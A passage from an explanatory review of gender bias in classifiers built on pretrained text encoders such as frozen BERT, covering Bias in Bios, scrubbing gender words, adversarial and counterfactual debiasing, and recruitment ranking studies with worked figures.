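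A correlation across occupations could have other causes, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the effect of gender words directly. They removed first names from the test biographies and swapped "he" for "she", "his" for "her" and so on, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies with the word lists, 12.2% with the averaged vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent network. The word-list classifier labeled some female rappers as models and some male paralegals as attorneys, but no longer did so when their pronouns were swapped.

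The swap changed nothing else in the text, so it is stronger evidence than the correlation is that the classifiers used gender. It probably understates the total effect of gender, since a biography with swapped pronouns can still mention a women's college or a husband. It also doesn't show how the same person would have fared as a man, because their life, and so their biography, would have been different.

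### What scrubbing left behind

Scrubbing reduced the TPR gaps and left the accuracy of the three classifiers roughly unchanged. The gaps remained large in some occupations and still correlated with the share of women in each occupation (0.74, 0.71 and 0.74).

Classifiers could still partly recover gender from the scrubbed text. De-Arteaga and colleagues drew 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations and trained classifiers to predict gender from their scrubbed biographies. The classifier using word lists was 65.5% accurate and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Occupational vocabulary could not explain this, because the sample was balanced by gender within each occupation.

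The attention weights suggest where the remaining gender signal came from. The recurrent network gave the most weight to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" when it predicted gender from scrubbed text. The same kind of network, trained to predict occupations, gave more weight to "women" in every occupation when the text was scrubbed than when the pronouns were available. This shift is what one would expect if the network used these words in place of the pronouns, though attention weights are only a rough guide to what changes a prediction.

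De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained the network on scrubbed text and then gave it biographies that still contained "she", a word absent from its training text. It put more attention on that word than a network trained with the pronouns in place. They attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which let a network respond to such words. In the notation above, a head that acquires weight along d from words like "husband" will apply the same weight to anything else that moves the vector along d.

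### How the gaps compound an imbalance

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that gaps of this kind do more than reproduce the existing imbalance in an occupation. If women are a minority of its members and the classifier also recognises them less often, they make up an even smaller share of the people it recognises. By Bayes' theorem,

share of women among recognised members = share of women × TPR(women) / TPR(everyone)

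In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. The classifier that used word lists recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, or 68.6% overall. Women therefore made up 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised (0.146 × 0.545 / 0.686).

The effect grows if each round's output becomes the next round's pool of candidates. If the two recognition rates stayed the same, the share of women would fall from 14.6% to about 4.4% after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation for ten rounds, in which women's share fell every round and the gap between the two rates widened as it did. The simulation simplifies the labour market. It has no newcomers, and it ignores people the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons, whom a recruiter using its output would also see.

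They connect the result with a principle from political philosophy about compounding injustice, which holds that people have a moral duty not to harm others through actions that draw on an earlier injustice against them and make it worse. Whether the principle applies to an occupation depends on why few women work in it, which the biographies do not show.

### The same pattern with frozen BERT

Saillenfest and Lemberger provide the corresponding figures for the [CLS] vector of frozen BERT-base. Their downstream head was a small neural network with a hidden layer, so the derivation for a linear head covers only its last layer. They trained it on unmodified vectors and averaged the results over five runs:

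| Measure | Frozen BERT |
|---|---|
| Occupation accuracy | 79.5% |
| RMS of the TPR gaps | 0.156 |
| Correlation of the TPR gap with the share of women | 0.84 |
| Demographic parity sum | 0.57 |

The typical gap between women and men in the same occupation is around 16 percentage points. The correlation of 0.84 means that the share of women in an occupation accounts for about 70% of the variation in the gaps. This correlation is within the range that De-Arteaga and colleagues found for their older models, so replacing word lists with a pretrained encoder has left the pattern much the same.

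A classifier that made no errors would have a demographic parity sum of about 0.45 on this dataset, based on the numbers of women and men in each occupation listed in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019). The head on frozen BERT scored 0.57, so its predictions differ more between women and men than their actual occupations do.

### When debiasing makes the gender signal clearer

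The surgeon example implies that the gap should grow as gender becomes easier to recover. Prost and colleagues came across a case of this while trying to reduce bias. Their classifier was a recurrent network like the one in *Bias in Bios*, built on GloVe word vectors that stayed fixed during training. This is close to the frozen-encoder pipeline, although much of the network above the vectors was trainable.

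They first applied a standard debiasing method from 2016. It finds the main gender direction in the word vectors, using pairs such as "he" and "she", and removes that component from every word that should be neutral, such as "surgeon" or "excellent". Words that are about gender by definition keep it. In a stronger version, Prost and colleagues removed the component from all words, "he" and "she" included, and gave the two members of each pair the same vector. They compared both with scrubbing:

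| Word vectors | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap | Accuracy of a gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Original GloVe, scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |

Standard debiasing increased the gap, by 20% according to Prost and colleagues, though the averages in their table give about 31%. Their gap is a plain average of absolute values, so it isn't comparable with the RMS figure for BERT.

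Their explanation is that the neutral words had been adding noise. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, but in the original vectors many of them have a gender component, which varies between biographies for reasons unrelated to the person's gender. The average component over all the words was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's, and the two groups overlapped so much that it was a poor guide to gender. The gendered words alone separated the groups clearly. Standard debiasing removes the gender component from the neutral words and leaves "he" and "she" as they were, so the average indicates gender much more reliably.

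The account is plausible, and the rise in the probe's accuracy from 86% to 88% is consistent with it, but that rise is small. In the surgeon example, it would widen the log-odds gap by about 6%, far less than the change in the TPR gap. The probe tested the network's last layer after the network had learned to predict occupations, so it may miss differences in the gender information available in the word vectors. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to chance.

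Prost and colleagues also tried the two parts of strong debiasing separately. Giving paired words the same vector lowered the gap to 0.080. Removing the gender direction from every word, without merging the pairs, produced a gap of 0.103, which is larger than with no debiasing. The vectors for "he" and "she" evidently differed in more than the removed direction, and the network could still use the remaining difference.

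### When the labels favour one gender

In occupation classification the label is a fact about the person. Many other systems learn from human judgements, which may be unfair, and the head can then acquire the unfairness through the same route. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* works this out for admissions to a master's programme in public policy. (Another example is the gender-biased hiring score in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026).)

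Isley and colleagues took 1,112 real applications, each scored between 4 and 20 by the admissions staff. They deliberately made the scores unfair by adding an average of b points to every man's score and subtracting the same amount from every woman's. They converted the documents into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and trained a linear model to predict the altered scores, leaving gender out of the inputs.

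To measure the result, they used a language model to prepare a male and a female version of each application, with different names, pronouns and other gender markers but the same content. They prove that, for an ideal predictor, the average difference in predicted score between the two versions is

difference = difference with fair labels + 2b × readability of gender

Readability here means how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man changes between the two versions. It was 91.2 percentage points, so almost all of the unfairness in the labels could pass into the predictions. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 2 × 0.912 = 1.15 points in favour of men, and the measured differences matched the formula almost exactly. When b reached 2.5, almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants.

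The proof assumes that the unfairness depends only on gender. If the staff had marked down only women with children, for example, the formula would not apply as it stands. It still shows that unfair labels and readable gender add to the difference only when both are present.

The term for fair labels is surprisingly negative, at −0.67, meaning that even with the original scores, the model rated the male version of an application lower. Isley and colleagues think the vectors failed to capture some qualities that the staff valued and that were more common among female applicants, so the model used gender as a substitute for the missing information.

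### Is it wrong to use a cue that works?

A head that uses gender is arguably just doing statistics properly, which economists call statistical discrimination. Patty and Penn (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that a rational decision-maker with incomplete information can produce unfair outcomes without intending to discriminate. In the surgeon example, the probabilities of 0.67 and 0.25 are correct. If the head had to label the 1,000 people with neutral biographies, it would label all the men surgeons and all the women something else, and it would be right 700 times. Without gender, it would be right at most 500 times.

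The usual reply concerns who bears the errors. Among those 1,000 people, the head correctly classifies all 400 male surgeons and none of the 100 female ones. The women's biographies are just as informative as the men's, but the head misclassifies them because of other women's occupations. This violates equality of opportunity, the criterion behind the TPR gap.

A gap in error rates between men and women does not by itself show that a classifier uses gender. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) explain that when two groups differ in how their true probabilities are distributed, a single threshold will generally produce different error rates even if the decision-maker treats the groups identically, a problem they call infra-marginality. For example, suppose female surgeons more often worked in specialties whose vocabulary resembles that of other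 physicians. A head with no information about gender would then miss a larger share of female surgeons than of male surgeons, because their texts would be harder to classify.

This objection is sound, so the RMS gap of 0.156 for frozen BERT does not by itself prove that the head used gender. Nor does the demographic parity sum, because a head with perfectly accurate probabilities can exaggerate group differences by outputting the likelier label. This happens with the neutral biographies, where it labels 100% of the men as surgeons although only 67% are. The objection is weaker against tests that keep the text otherwise fixed, because when changing "she" to "he" changes a prediction, the difficulty of the biography can't be the reason.

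The argument that gender is a useful cue also depends on conditions that often don't hold. The link between gender and occupation must be the same where people use the classifier as it was in the training data. When it wasn't, in the experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, accuracy collapsed. The labels must also be fair. In the admissions experiment, the model predicted the unfair scores well, but the applicants it ranked highest were less qualified by the original scores.

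Even where both conditions hold, gender may be useful only because the vector lacks more relevant information that correlates with it. Isley and colleagues suggest this could also explain why a hiring tool at Amazon reportedly penalised résumés containing the word "women's". A model without job-relevant information correlated with gender could have done the same, although most people blamed biased hiring records. When they added 396 measures of grades, work experience and recommendation letters to the text vectors in their own data, the preference for the female version of an application virtually disappeared.

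## Does deleting names and pronouns from the text stop the leak?

Scrubbing removes much of the gender information in a frozen encoder's vectors, but what remains can still affect decisions. Using older classifiers, De-Arteaga and colleagues found gender cues in scrubbed biographies. A 2026 recruitment study repeated the test with BERT and eight other encoders. With BERT, scrubbing lowered a gender classifier's accuracy from 99.0% to 77.4%.

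### Nine encoders before and after scrubbing

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs for research on fairness in hiring. Each CV has a short biography, seven measures of competency based on things like education, experience and languages, and one measure of how well the candidate's sector suits the job. Half the candidates are women and half are men, so guessing a candidate's gender at random would be right 50% of the time. FairCVdb supplies every biography in two versions, the original and one without names, pronouns and titles.

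Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys encoded both versions with nine frozen models. For BERT they used mean pooling, so they didn't test its [CLS] vector. They then trained a small neural network to predict gender from each biography's vector and the structured features together.

| Encoder | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| GloVe | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| BERT-base | 99.0% | 77.4% |
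| RoBERTa-base | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| MPNet-base | 99.3% | 77.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 98.4% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 99.2% | 76.6% |

With every encoder, at least half of the original margin over chance survived. For BERT, the margin fell from 49 points to 27.

The fastText representation averages fixed word vectors, ignoring context and word order, yet it still allowed gender to be predicted with 74.5% accuracy. BERT raised accuracy by only three points. Most of the remaining gender signal therefore probably comes from which words a biography contains rather than how they combine.

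Some of the signal may come from the structured features, which the gender classifier also received, rather than from the text. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys don't report how well those features alone predict gender, so 77.4% doesn't measure leakage from BERT alone. But the features were the same for all nine encoders, so they can't explain the differences between encoders.

### What still reveals gender

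In Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, researchers at the University of Melbourne say it is nearly impossible to hide gender in a CV because of how people talk, where they work and what they study.

Occupation is the most obvious remaining cue. Its strength in Bias in Bios follows from the demographic parity sum of about 0.45 for a classifier that makes no errors. If women and men were equally numerous, someone who knew only a person's occupation and always guessed its more typical gender would be right this often:

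accuracy = 1/2 + 0.45/4 ≈ 61%

Occupation alone would thus raise accuracy about 11 points above chance. This figure doesn't carry over directly to FairCVdb, which balances gender and occupational sectors. But occupations within a sector could still differ in their gender makeup. For example, a health sector with equal numbers of women and men could consist mostly of female nurses and male surgeons.

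Texts about people with the same job still contain other gender cues. These include the family words that De-Arteaga and colleagues found, and can include institutions, such as a professional association for women. Topics can also differ, for instance if female physicians more often work in obstetrics and male physicians in orthopaedics.

A longer deletion list would catch some of these. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys mention replacing "mother" with "parent" and "fireman" with "firefighter". They also mention a 2025 proposal to translate a CV into another language and back, which should remove some personal phrasing. Topics are harder to remove because the downstream head relies on them. Deleting "obstetrics" from a physician's biography would remove a gender cue, but also evidence that the person is a physician.

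### Gendered word choice in machine-written résumés

These cues can come from word choice as well as from differences in people's lives. Two 2026 studies of résumés written by language models found that gender can affect the wording even when the qualifications are the same. The studies used other classifiers and machine-written text, so their accuracies are not comparable with the 77.4% for BERT.

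In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half of them female. Several language models each wrote a résumé in German for every combination, which gave 1,200 résumés per model. Any systematic difference between the men's and women's résumés therefore had to come from the model's response to the name.

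They then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered nouns. For example, they changed both *Kaufmann* (salesman) and *Kauffrau* (saleswoman) to *Kauf-mann/-frau*. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on weighted word counts to predict whether the original name was male or female. They kept all résumés based on the same profile in either the training data or the test data, and averaged the results over 30 random splits:

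| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% |

The most consistent cue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which predicted a female name in all 30 splits for all three models. In men's résumés, GPT-4o-mini tended to use a gendered word for specialist instead, while Gemini tended to use *Profi* (professional). The neutralising step had merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, the male and female forms of "specialist", but the merged word still differed from *Fachkraft*, so the classifier could use that difference. For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier needed only about five words on average.

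A scrubbing list based on stereotypes would probably have missed this. Leininger and colleagues also compared the résumés with established lists of assertive and caring words and found no consistent gender difference across the models. Merging all three words for "specialist" into one would remove the main cue they found, though a classifier might then rely on others.

The same method barely detected ethnicity. When Leininger and colleagues tried to tell German names from Turkish ones, accuracy was 50.0% to 52.1% for the same three models. The gender result is therefore less likely to be an artefact of the procedure, but it rests on only 30 profiles and on a language in which many job titles are marked for gender.

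The second study, *Automating Inequality?*, appeared in PNAS on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes the study's main experiment, in which six language models wrote 35,280 English résumés for 98 occupations. The researchers assigned each job seeker's gender at random in the prompt. After they removed direct references to gender from the résumés, a classifier still identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy.

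Some of this signal may come from details that the models invented. Bot Mutiny reports that gender differences in the generated text shrank when the prompts gave more specific information about education and experience. The models could also invent details in the German study, because its prompt told them to make realistic assumptions where a profile lacked information. Asking for gender-neutral writing, by contrast, left much of the bias in place.

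The PNAS study also tested how language models score applicants. The management researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models penalised women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. The two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall average. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. These figures don't isolate the effect of leftover cues, because some of the experiments signalled gender through a name or an explicit statement.

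### How the remaining signal affects a ranking

Each CV in FairCVdb has both an unbiased suitability score and a gender-biased one, so researchers can test whether leftover gender cues affect a decision. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained their scoring network on the biased scores because real employers rarely have unbiased ones. They then ranked the 4,800 test candidates by predicted score and counted how many of the 100 with the highest unbiased scores were in the network's top 100.

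With BERT and the original biographies, the network found 45 of the 49 men among the best 100 candidates (a recall of 0.918), but only 20 of the 51 women (0.392). Its list contained 79 men and 21 women, so 34 of the men on it were not among the best 100, compared with one of the women.

With scrubbed biographies, the network found 40 of the best male candidates (recall 0.816) and 34 of the best female candidates (recall 0.667). That is 74 in total, up from 65. Its average error on the biased scores it was trained on rose from 0.039 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1, so using that measure alone would have made scrubbing look harmful.

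A rough calculation shows why 77% accuracy still matters. As Isley and colleagues found, unfairness in the labels reaches the predictions in proportion to how readable gender is. Suppose the network receives a simple male-or-female signal that is right with probability a. The average estimated probability of being a man is then a² + (1 − a)² for men and 2a(1 − a) for women. The difference between them is the share of a gender penalty that reaches the predictions:

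share = (2a − 1)²

The share is 96% for a = 0.990 and 30% for a = 0.774, so scrubbing would cut the average penalty to about a third of its former size.

The measured scores agree with this estimate. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared the distributions of men's and women's predicted scores using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence fell from 0.217 to 0.023. If both distributions were bell curves with the same spread, the KL divergence would be proportional to the square of the distance between their averages, so that distance would have shrunk to 33% of its original size. The close match may be partly luck, because real scores need not follow bell curves and the network's tuning also affected the result.

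### Training the network to ignore gender

One can also train the downstream network to discard gender information instead of deleting gender words from the text. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did this with gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training that trains two parts of a network toward opposite objectives. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues had used a similar approach for recruitment in 2025. BERT stays frozen, so its vectors contain as much gender information as before.

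The network has a set of shared layers, which turn the biography's vector and the structured features into a new vector z. Two heads use z, one to predict the hiring score and the other to predict gender. A reversal layer sits between z and the gender head. Each training step works as follows:

1. The shared layers compute z, and the two heads make their predictions. The reversal layer passes z on unchanged.
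2. The training program computes the total loss, L = L(score) + λ·L(gender), where each term measures the error of one head and λ sets the weight of the second.
3. Both heads adjust their weights to reduce their own errors, so the gender head gets better at predicting gender.
4. The program works out how the shared layers should change. The reversal layer multiplies the gender head's part of this signal by −1, so the shared layers move in the direction that makes gender harder to predict.

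With η for the step size, the weights θ of the shared layers change by

Δθ = −η · (∇L(score) − λ·∇L(gender))

Without the reversal layer, the minus sign inside the brackets would be a plus, and the shared layers would help the gender head.

Suppose z is a single number, equal to 0.5 for one woman, and the gender head gives a 73% probability that she is a woman. Raising z would reduce the head's error, so an ordinary training step would raise it to 0.55. The reversed signal instead lowers z to about 0.45, and the head's probability drops to 71%. Over many steps, z should lose the information the gender head can use, while the score head keeps z useful for predicting suitability.

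This only works against the gender head that takes part in the training. A new probe might still find gender in z, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys report no such test. Their evidence that the method works comes from the rankings. For BERT, the results were:

| Text | Training | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0.918 | 0.392 | 0.526 |
| Original | Gradient reversal | 0.939 | 0.490 | 0.449 |
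| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 0.816 | 0.667 | 0.150 |
| Scrubbed | Gradient reversal | 0.918 | 0.686 | 0.232 |

(The paper lists the second gap as 0.486, but its own recall figures give 0.449.)

On the original text, gradient reversal helped much less than scrubbing. The network found five more of the best women and one more of the best men, which left a gap three times as large as after scrubbing alone. BERT benefited least of the nine encoders, whereas with RoBERTa gradient reversal cut the gap from 0.545 to 0.212. Scrubbing alone still gave a smaller gap than gradient reversal alone for every encoder except GloVe, and a lower KL divergence for all nine.

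The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient reversal, because Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tuned each network separately. They favoured settings with a low KL divergence, as long as the error on the biased scores was no more than 30% (original text) or 10% (scrubbed text) above the error without any fairness goal. Even the networks in the "ordinary" rows were therefore partly selected for fairness.

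The errors suggest that this tuning mattered. With BERT and the original text, gradient reversal lowered the error in predicting biased scores from 0.039 to 0.034, although removing gender should by itself have raised it. Perhaps tuning reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to make it fairer, while gradient reversal allowed settings that lost less accuracy.

### Using both methods together

Adding gradient reversal to scrubbed text raised BERT's recall for both groups but widened the gap between them. The network found five more of the best men and only one more of the best women. The combination found 80 of the 100 best candidates, compared with 74 for scrubbing alone, so it is better for an employer who wants as many of them as possible but worse for one who wants equal recall for men and women.

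Other fairness measures improved slightly. The KL divergence fell from 0.023 to 0.021, and the ratio of women to men in the top 100 rose from 0.724 to 0.754, which most likely means 43 women instead of 42. The gender make-up of the list barely changed, but more of the men on it belonged there, which demographic parity doesn't measure.

The wider gap could easily be due to chance. Classifying one more man correctly raises men's recall by two percentage points, so the increase of 0.082 amounts to about four men. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also evaluated each final network only once, without repeating the training to see how much the results vary. Across the nine encoders, adding gradient reversal to scrubbed text narrowed the gap for five and widened it for four.

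Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement scrubbing but not replace it. Their evidence that it complements scrubbing is weaker than their evidence that it can't replace it. On scrubbed text, gradient reversal helped find more of the best candidates with almost every encoder, but didn't reliably make recall more equal. Real CVs may be harder to scrub than these synthetic ones because their gender cues are more varied and less predictable.

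## Does debiasing the encoder's weights reach the downstream classifier?

Upstream debiasing changes the encoder, or adds a trained filter to it, before anyone trains a classifier for a particular task. Gradient reversal in the recruitment study instead trained only a small network above BERT. With upstream debiasing, one organisation could debias an encoder once for everyone who uses it, and those users wouldn't need to collect gender labels. But in tests on Bias in Bios, it has lowered the average TPR gap by at most about two percentage points, and several methods haven't lowered it measurably.

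Most of these tests fine-tuned the debiased encoder on the new task, which can restore the gender information that debiasing removed. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but a new classifier head can still use any that remains.

### Pretraining on gender-swapped text

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) continues the encoder's pretraining on text that includes a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, so "She is a nurse" appears alongside "He is a nurse". The network still predicts masked words. Because "nurse" now occurs equally often with both pronouns, it no longer helps predict the pronoun, and training is less likely to give "nurse" a female component.

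Masked-word prediction still encourages the network to encode any gender that the text states. Predicting the masked "her" in "She finished her training" depends on the gender of "she", just as predicting "his" in the swapped copy depends on the gender of "he". CDA should therefore weaken stereotypes but leave explicit gender in place.

The evidence fits this expectation. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested versions of BERT-large and ALBERT-large (a relative of BERT with far fewer weights) pretrained with CDA by Webster and colleagues (2020). They trained a linear probe to separate the vectors of female words such as "actress" from those of male words such as "uncle", and applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "carpenter" in sentences without any gendered word. With BERT-large, CDA lowered the probe's accuracy on new gendered words only from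 100% to 99%. The share of stereotyped words for which the probe's prediction matched the stereotype fell from 78% to 75%. With ALBERT-large, that share fell more, from 83% to 63%.

### Adding a filter to a frozen encoder

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, so Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *FairFil*, left the encoder frozen and trained a small network to filter its output. The training data are pairs of sentences that differ only in their gendered words, such as "He is good at playing his basketball" and "She is good at playing her basketball". One training step works as follows:

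1. The frozen encoder converts each sentence and its swapped copy into vectors, z and z′.
2. The filter f converts these into new vectors, d = f(z) and d′ = f(z′).
3. A scoring function g rates how well d matches the d′ of every sentence in the batch.
4. The training program adjusts f and g so that each sentence scores higher with its own copy than with the copies of other sentences.

With N sentences in the batch, the quantity to maximise is

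I(match) = (1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp g(dᵢ, dᵢ′) / ( (1/N) · Σⱼ exp g(dᵢ, dⱼ′) ) ]

In a batch of four, suppose each sentence scores 2 with its own copy and 0 with the other three. The value is then log(7.39 / 2.60) = 1.05. It would be 0 if all scores were equal, and it cannot exceed log 4 = 1.39. This training is called contrastive because the network learns by contrasting matching pairs with mismatched ones.

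Gender can't help to match a sentence with its copy, since the two always differ in gender. The filter therefore does well by keeping what they share, which is the rest of the meaning. However, this objective doesn't penalise gender information in a part of d that the scoring function ignores. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a second term, which estimates how much information d carries about the vector of a gendered word in the sentence, such as "he". The full loss to minimise is

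L = −I(match) + β · I(gender word)

where β sets the weight of the second term.

The method assumes that a sentence's gender bias comes only from words on a list of gendered terms. The filter gets no direct training against cues such as "obstetrics", which has no male or female counterpart to swap in.

Cheng and colleagues measured fairness with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which extends WEAT from words to short template sentences. They used downstream tasks to check that the filtered vectors remained useful. They report better results on both than Sent-Debias, an earlier method that subtracts gender directions from finished vectors. Neither evaluation measures whether a classifier recognises women and men equally well.

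### Debiasing on one task, then transferring

The best evidence that upstream debiasing can carry over comes from Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on one dataset while reducing bias. Then they replaced the classification head and fine-tuned the whole network on a second dataset without debiasing.

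For gender, they used adversarial training in the first stage, as the recruitment study did, but here it changed the encoder's own weights. To test the approach under easy conditions, they split Bias in Bios into halves, debiased on one half and fine-tuned on the other:

| Training | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Second half only | 85.5% | 13.8 |
| Second half only, with adversarial training | 85.1% | 9.6 |
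| First half, then second half | 85.8% | 12.6 |
| First half with adversarial training, then second half | 85.9% | 12.0 |

The gap fell by 1.8 points with adversarial training in the first stage, but it also fell by 1.2 points when the first stage involved no debiasing. Only the remaining 0.6 points can be credited to the adversarial training, and with three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.5, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Adversarial training on the final task reduced the gap by 4.2 points.

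Transfer to a different task worked less well. Jin and colleagues also debiased RoBERTa on Bias in Bios and then fine-tuned it for coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person or thing. They measured how much better the system did on sentences that fitted gender stereotypes about jobs than on sentences that contradicted them. This gap was 8.0 points when RoBERTa was fine-tuned on coreference alone. Training on biographies first raised it to 10.5 points with ordinary training and 9.3 with debiased training, so debiasing offset only part of the bias that the transfer had introduced.

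Jin and colleagues had their clearest successes in hate speech detection, where a classifier may wrongly flag harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. When both stages used the same kind of data, a measure of unequal false alarms across groups fell from 21.5 to 10.0, compared with 17.7 for ordinary transfer. They used a different method there, which penalised the network for relying on words from a list of group names, and they found it ineffective for gender.

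They also tried freezing the debiased encoder in the second stage, but only for hate speech and for bias against African American English. Freezing lowered bias in one of three transfers and raised it in the other two. In the dialect test, which treated all tweets in African American English as harmless, the frozen version classified 64.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% for the fine-tuned version. Jin and colleagues suggest that freezing limits what the network can express, making it more likely to rely on simple but misleading cues. These results may not carry over to gender, but they are a reason not to assume that freezing preserves the benefit of debiasing.

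### Why bias scores improve when TPR gaps don't

Tokpo and colleagues compared several debiased encoders on both kinds of measure. Besides CDA and Sent-Debias, they tested Context-debias, a 2021 method that retrains the encoder to make the vectors of stereotyped words perpendicular to those of gendered words. They fine-tuned each model on 14 occupations from Bias in Bios, the seven with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. For BERT-large, the results were:

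| Version | SEAT | LPBS | Probe on stereotyped words | TPR gap | Effect of swapping gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| CDA | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.132 | 0.047 |
| Sent-Debias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.132 | 0.007 |

The log probability bias score (LPBS) measures how much a word such as "doctor" changes the model's preference between "he" and "she" when the model fills in a blank. The last column shows the average change in the classifier's predicted probability after Tokpo and colleagues swapped the gendered words in a biography.

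Context-debias nearly eliminated the SEAT effect, but the change in the classifier's TPR gap was within the error margin of 0.02 to 0.03. The method also made the other bias score, LPBS, worse.

Part of the explanation is that Context-debias trains the encoder on nearly the same quantity that SEAT measures. For a stereotyped word x, a set A of female words and a set B of male words, SEAT starts from

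s(x, A, B) = average of cos(x, a) over A − average of cos(x, b) over B

The cosine of two perpendicular vectors is zero, so the score has to fall, but the stereotype may remain in another direction. Suppose "she" is (1, 0), "he" is (−1, 0), every female-stereotyped word is (0, 1), and every male-stereotyped word is (0, −1). All the cosines in the formula are zero, but a classifier can still separate the two groups of words perfectly using the second coordinate.

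A low score may also mean that the gender signal has shrunk but not disappeared. After Sent-Debias, the probe's average confidence fell from 20 percentage points above an even guess to 2, but its accuracy on stereotyped words fell only from 78% to 76%. If debiasing shrinks a component of the vector from 0.3 to 0.003, a head can compensate by making the corresponding weight a hundred times larger, though training may not push the weight that far, particularly with little data.

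SEAT also tests selected words in isolation or in bland sentences, so it leaves out most of what matters in a biography, which may repeat "she" several times. Methods that neutralise "nurse" usually leave "she" unchanged, and Prost and colleagues found that such debiasing could even increase the TPR gap in an older type of model.

After Sent-Debias, swapping gendered words hardly affected the classifier's predictions any more, but its TPR gap was almost unchanged. Most of the gap must then come from something other than those words, such as topics that differ between women's and men's biographies, or one gender's biographies being harder to classify.

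Tokpo and colleagues conclude that these methods can hide bias instead of removing it, and recommend combining them with changes to the task data. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each training biography lowered the TPR gap to 0.122 with the original BERT-large and to 0.116 with the CDA version. They describe the improvement from such changes as significant, though the error margins overlap. Because they fine-tuned every model, the results don't show whether the debiasing failed or fine-tuning undid it.

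### Does downstream bias come from pretraining or from the task data?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether a classifier's bias comes mainly from the pretrained encoder or from the task data. If the encoder is the main source, debiasing it should help everyone who uses it, but if the task data is, debiasing should focus on that data instead.

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, trace the bias to pretraining. They fine-tuned seven models from the BERT family to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each model they used three lists of gendered words (5, 17 and 341 pairs) and three versions of the training reviews: the original, one without the listed words, and one with a male and a female copy of every review. This produced 63 classifiers. They then made a male and a female copy of each test review and compared the two copies' scores, which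 ran from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

The difference was statistically significant for 57 classifiers, of which 41 favoured the male copy and 16 the female one. Changing the training reviews usually had little effect. For BERT-base and the longest word list, the average absolute difference was 0.0056 with the original reviews, 0.0060 with gendered words removed and 0.0055 with balanced copies. The choice of model had a larger effect, with averages on the original reviews ranging from 0.0036 for RoBERTa-base to 0.0172 for ALBERT-large. Larger versions of a model were more biased than smaller ones.

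The argument is partly convincing. If the training reviews never contained the word "actress", the classifier's response to it must depend on what the encoder learned in pretraining. But the differences are tiny. A shift of 0.0056 would rarely turn a positive review into a negative one, and it is statistically significant because there are 25,000 test reviews. Jentzsch and Turan also didn't compare the effect with that of swapping neutral words, so part of it may be a general sensitivity to wording. The task data sometimes mattered too. For ALBERT-large and pronouns, balancing the reviews reduced the difference from 0.0086 to 0.0016.

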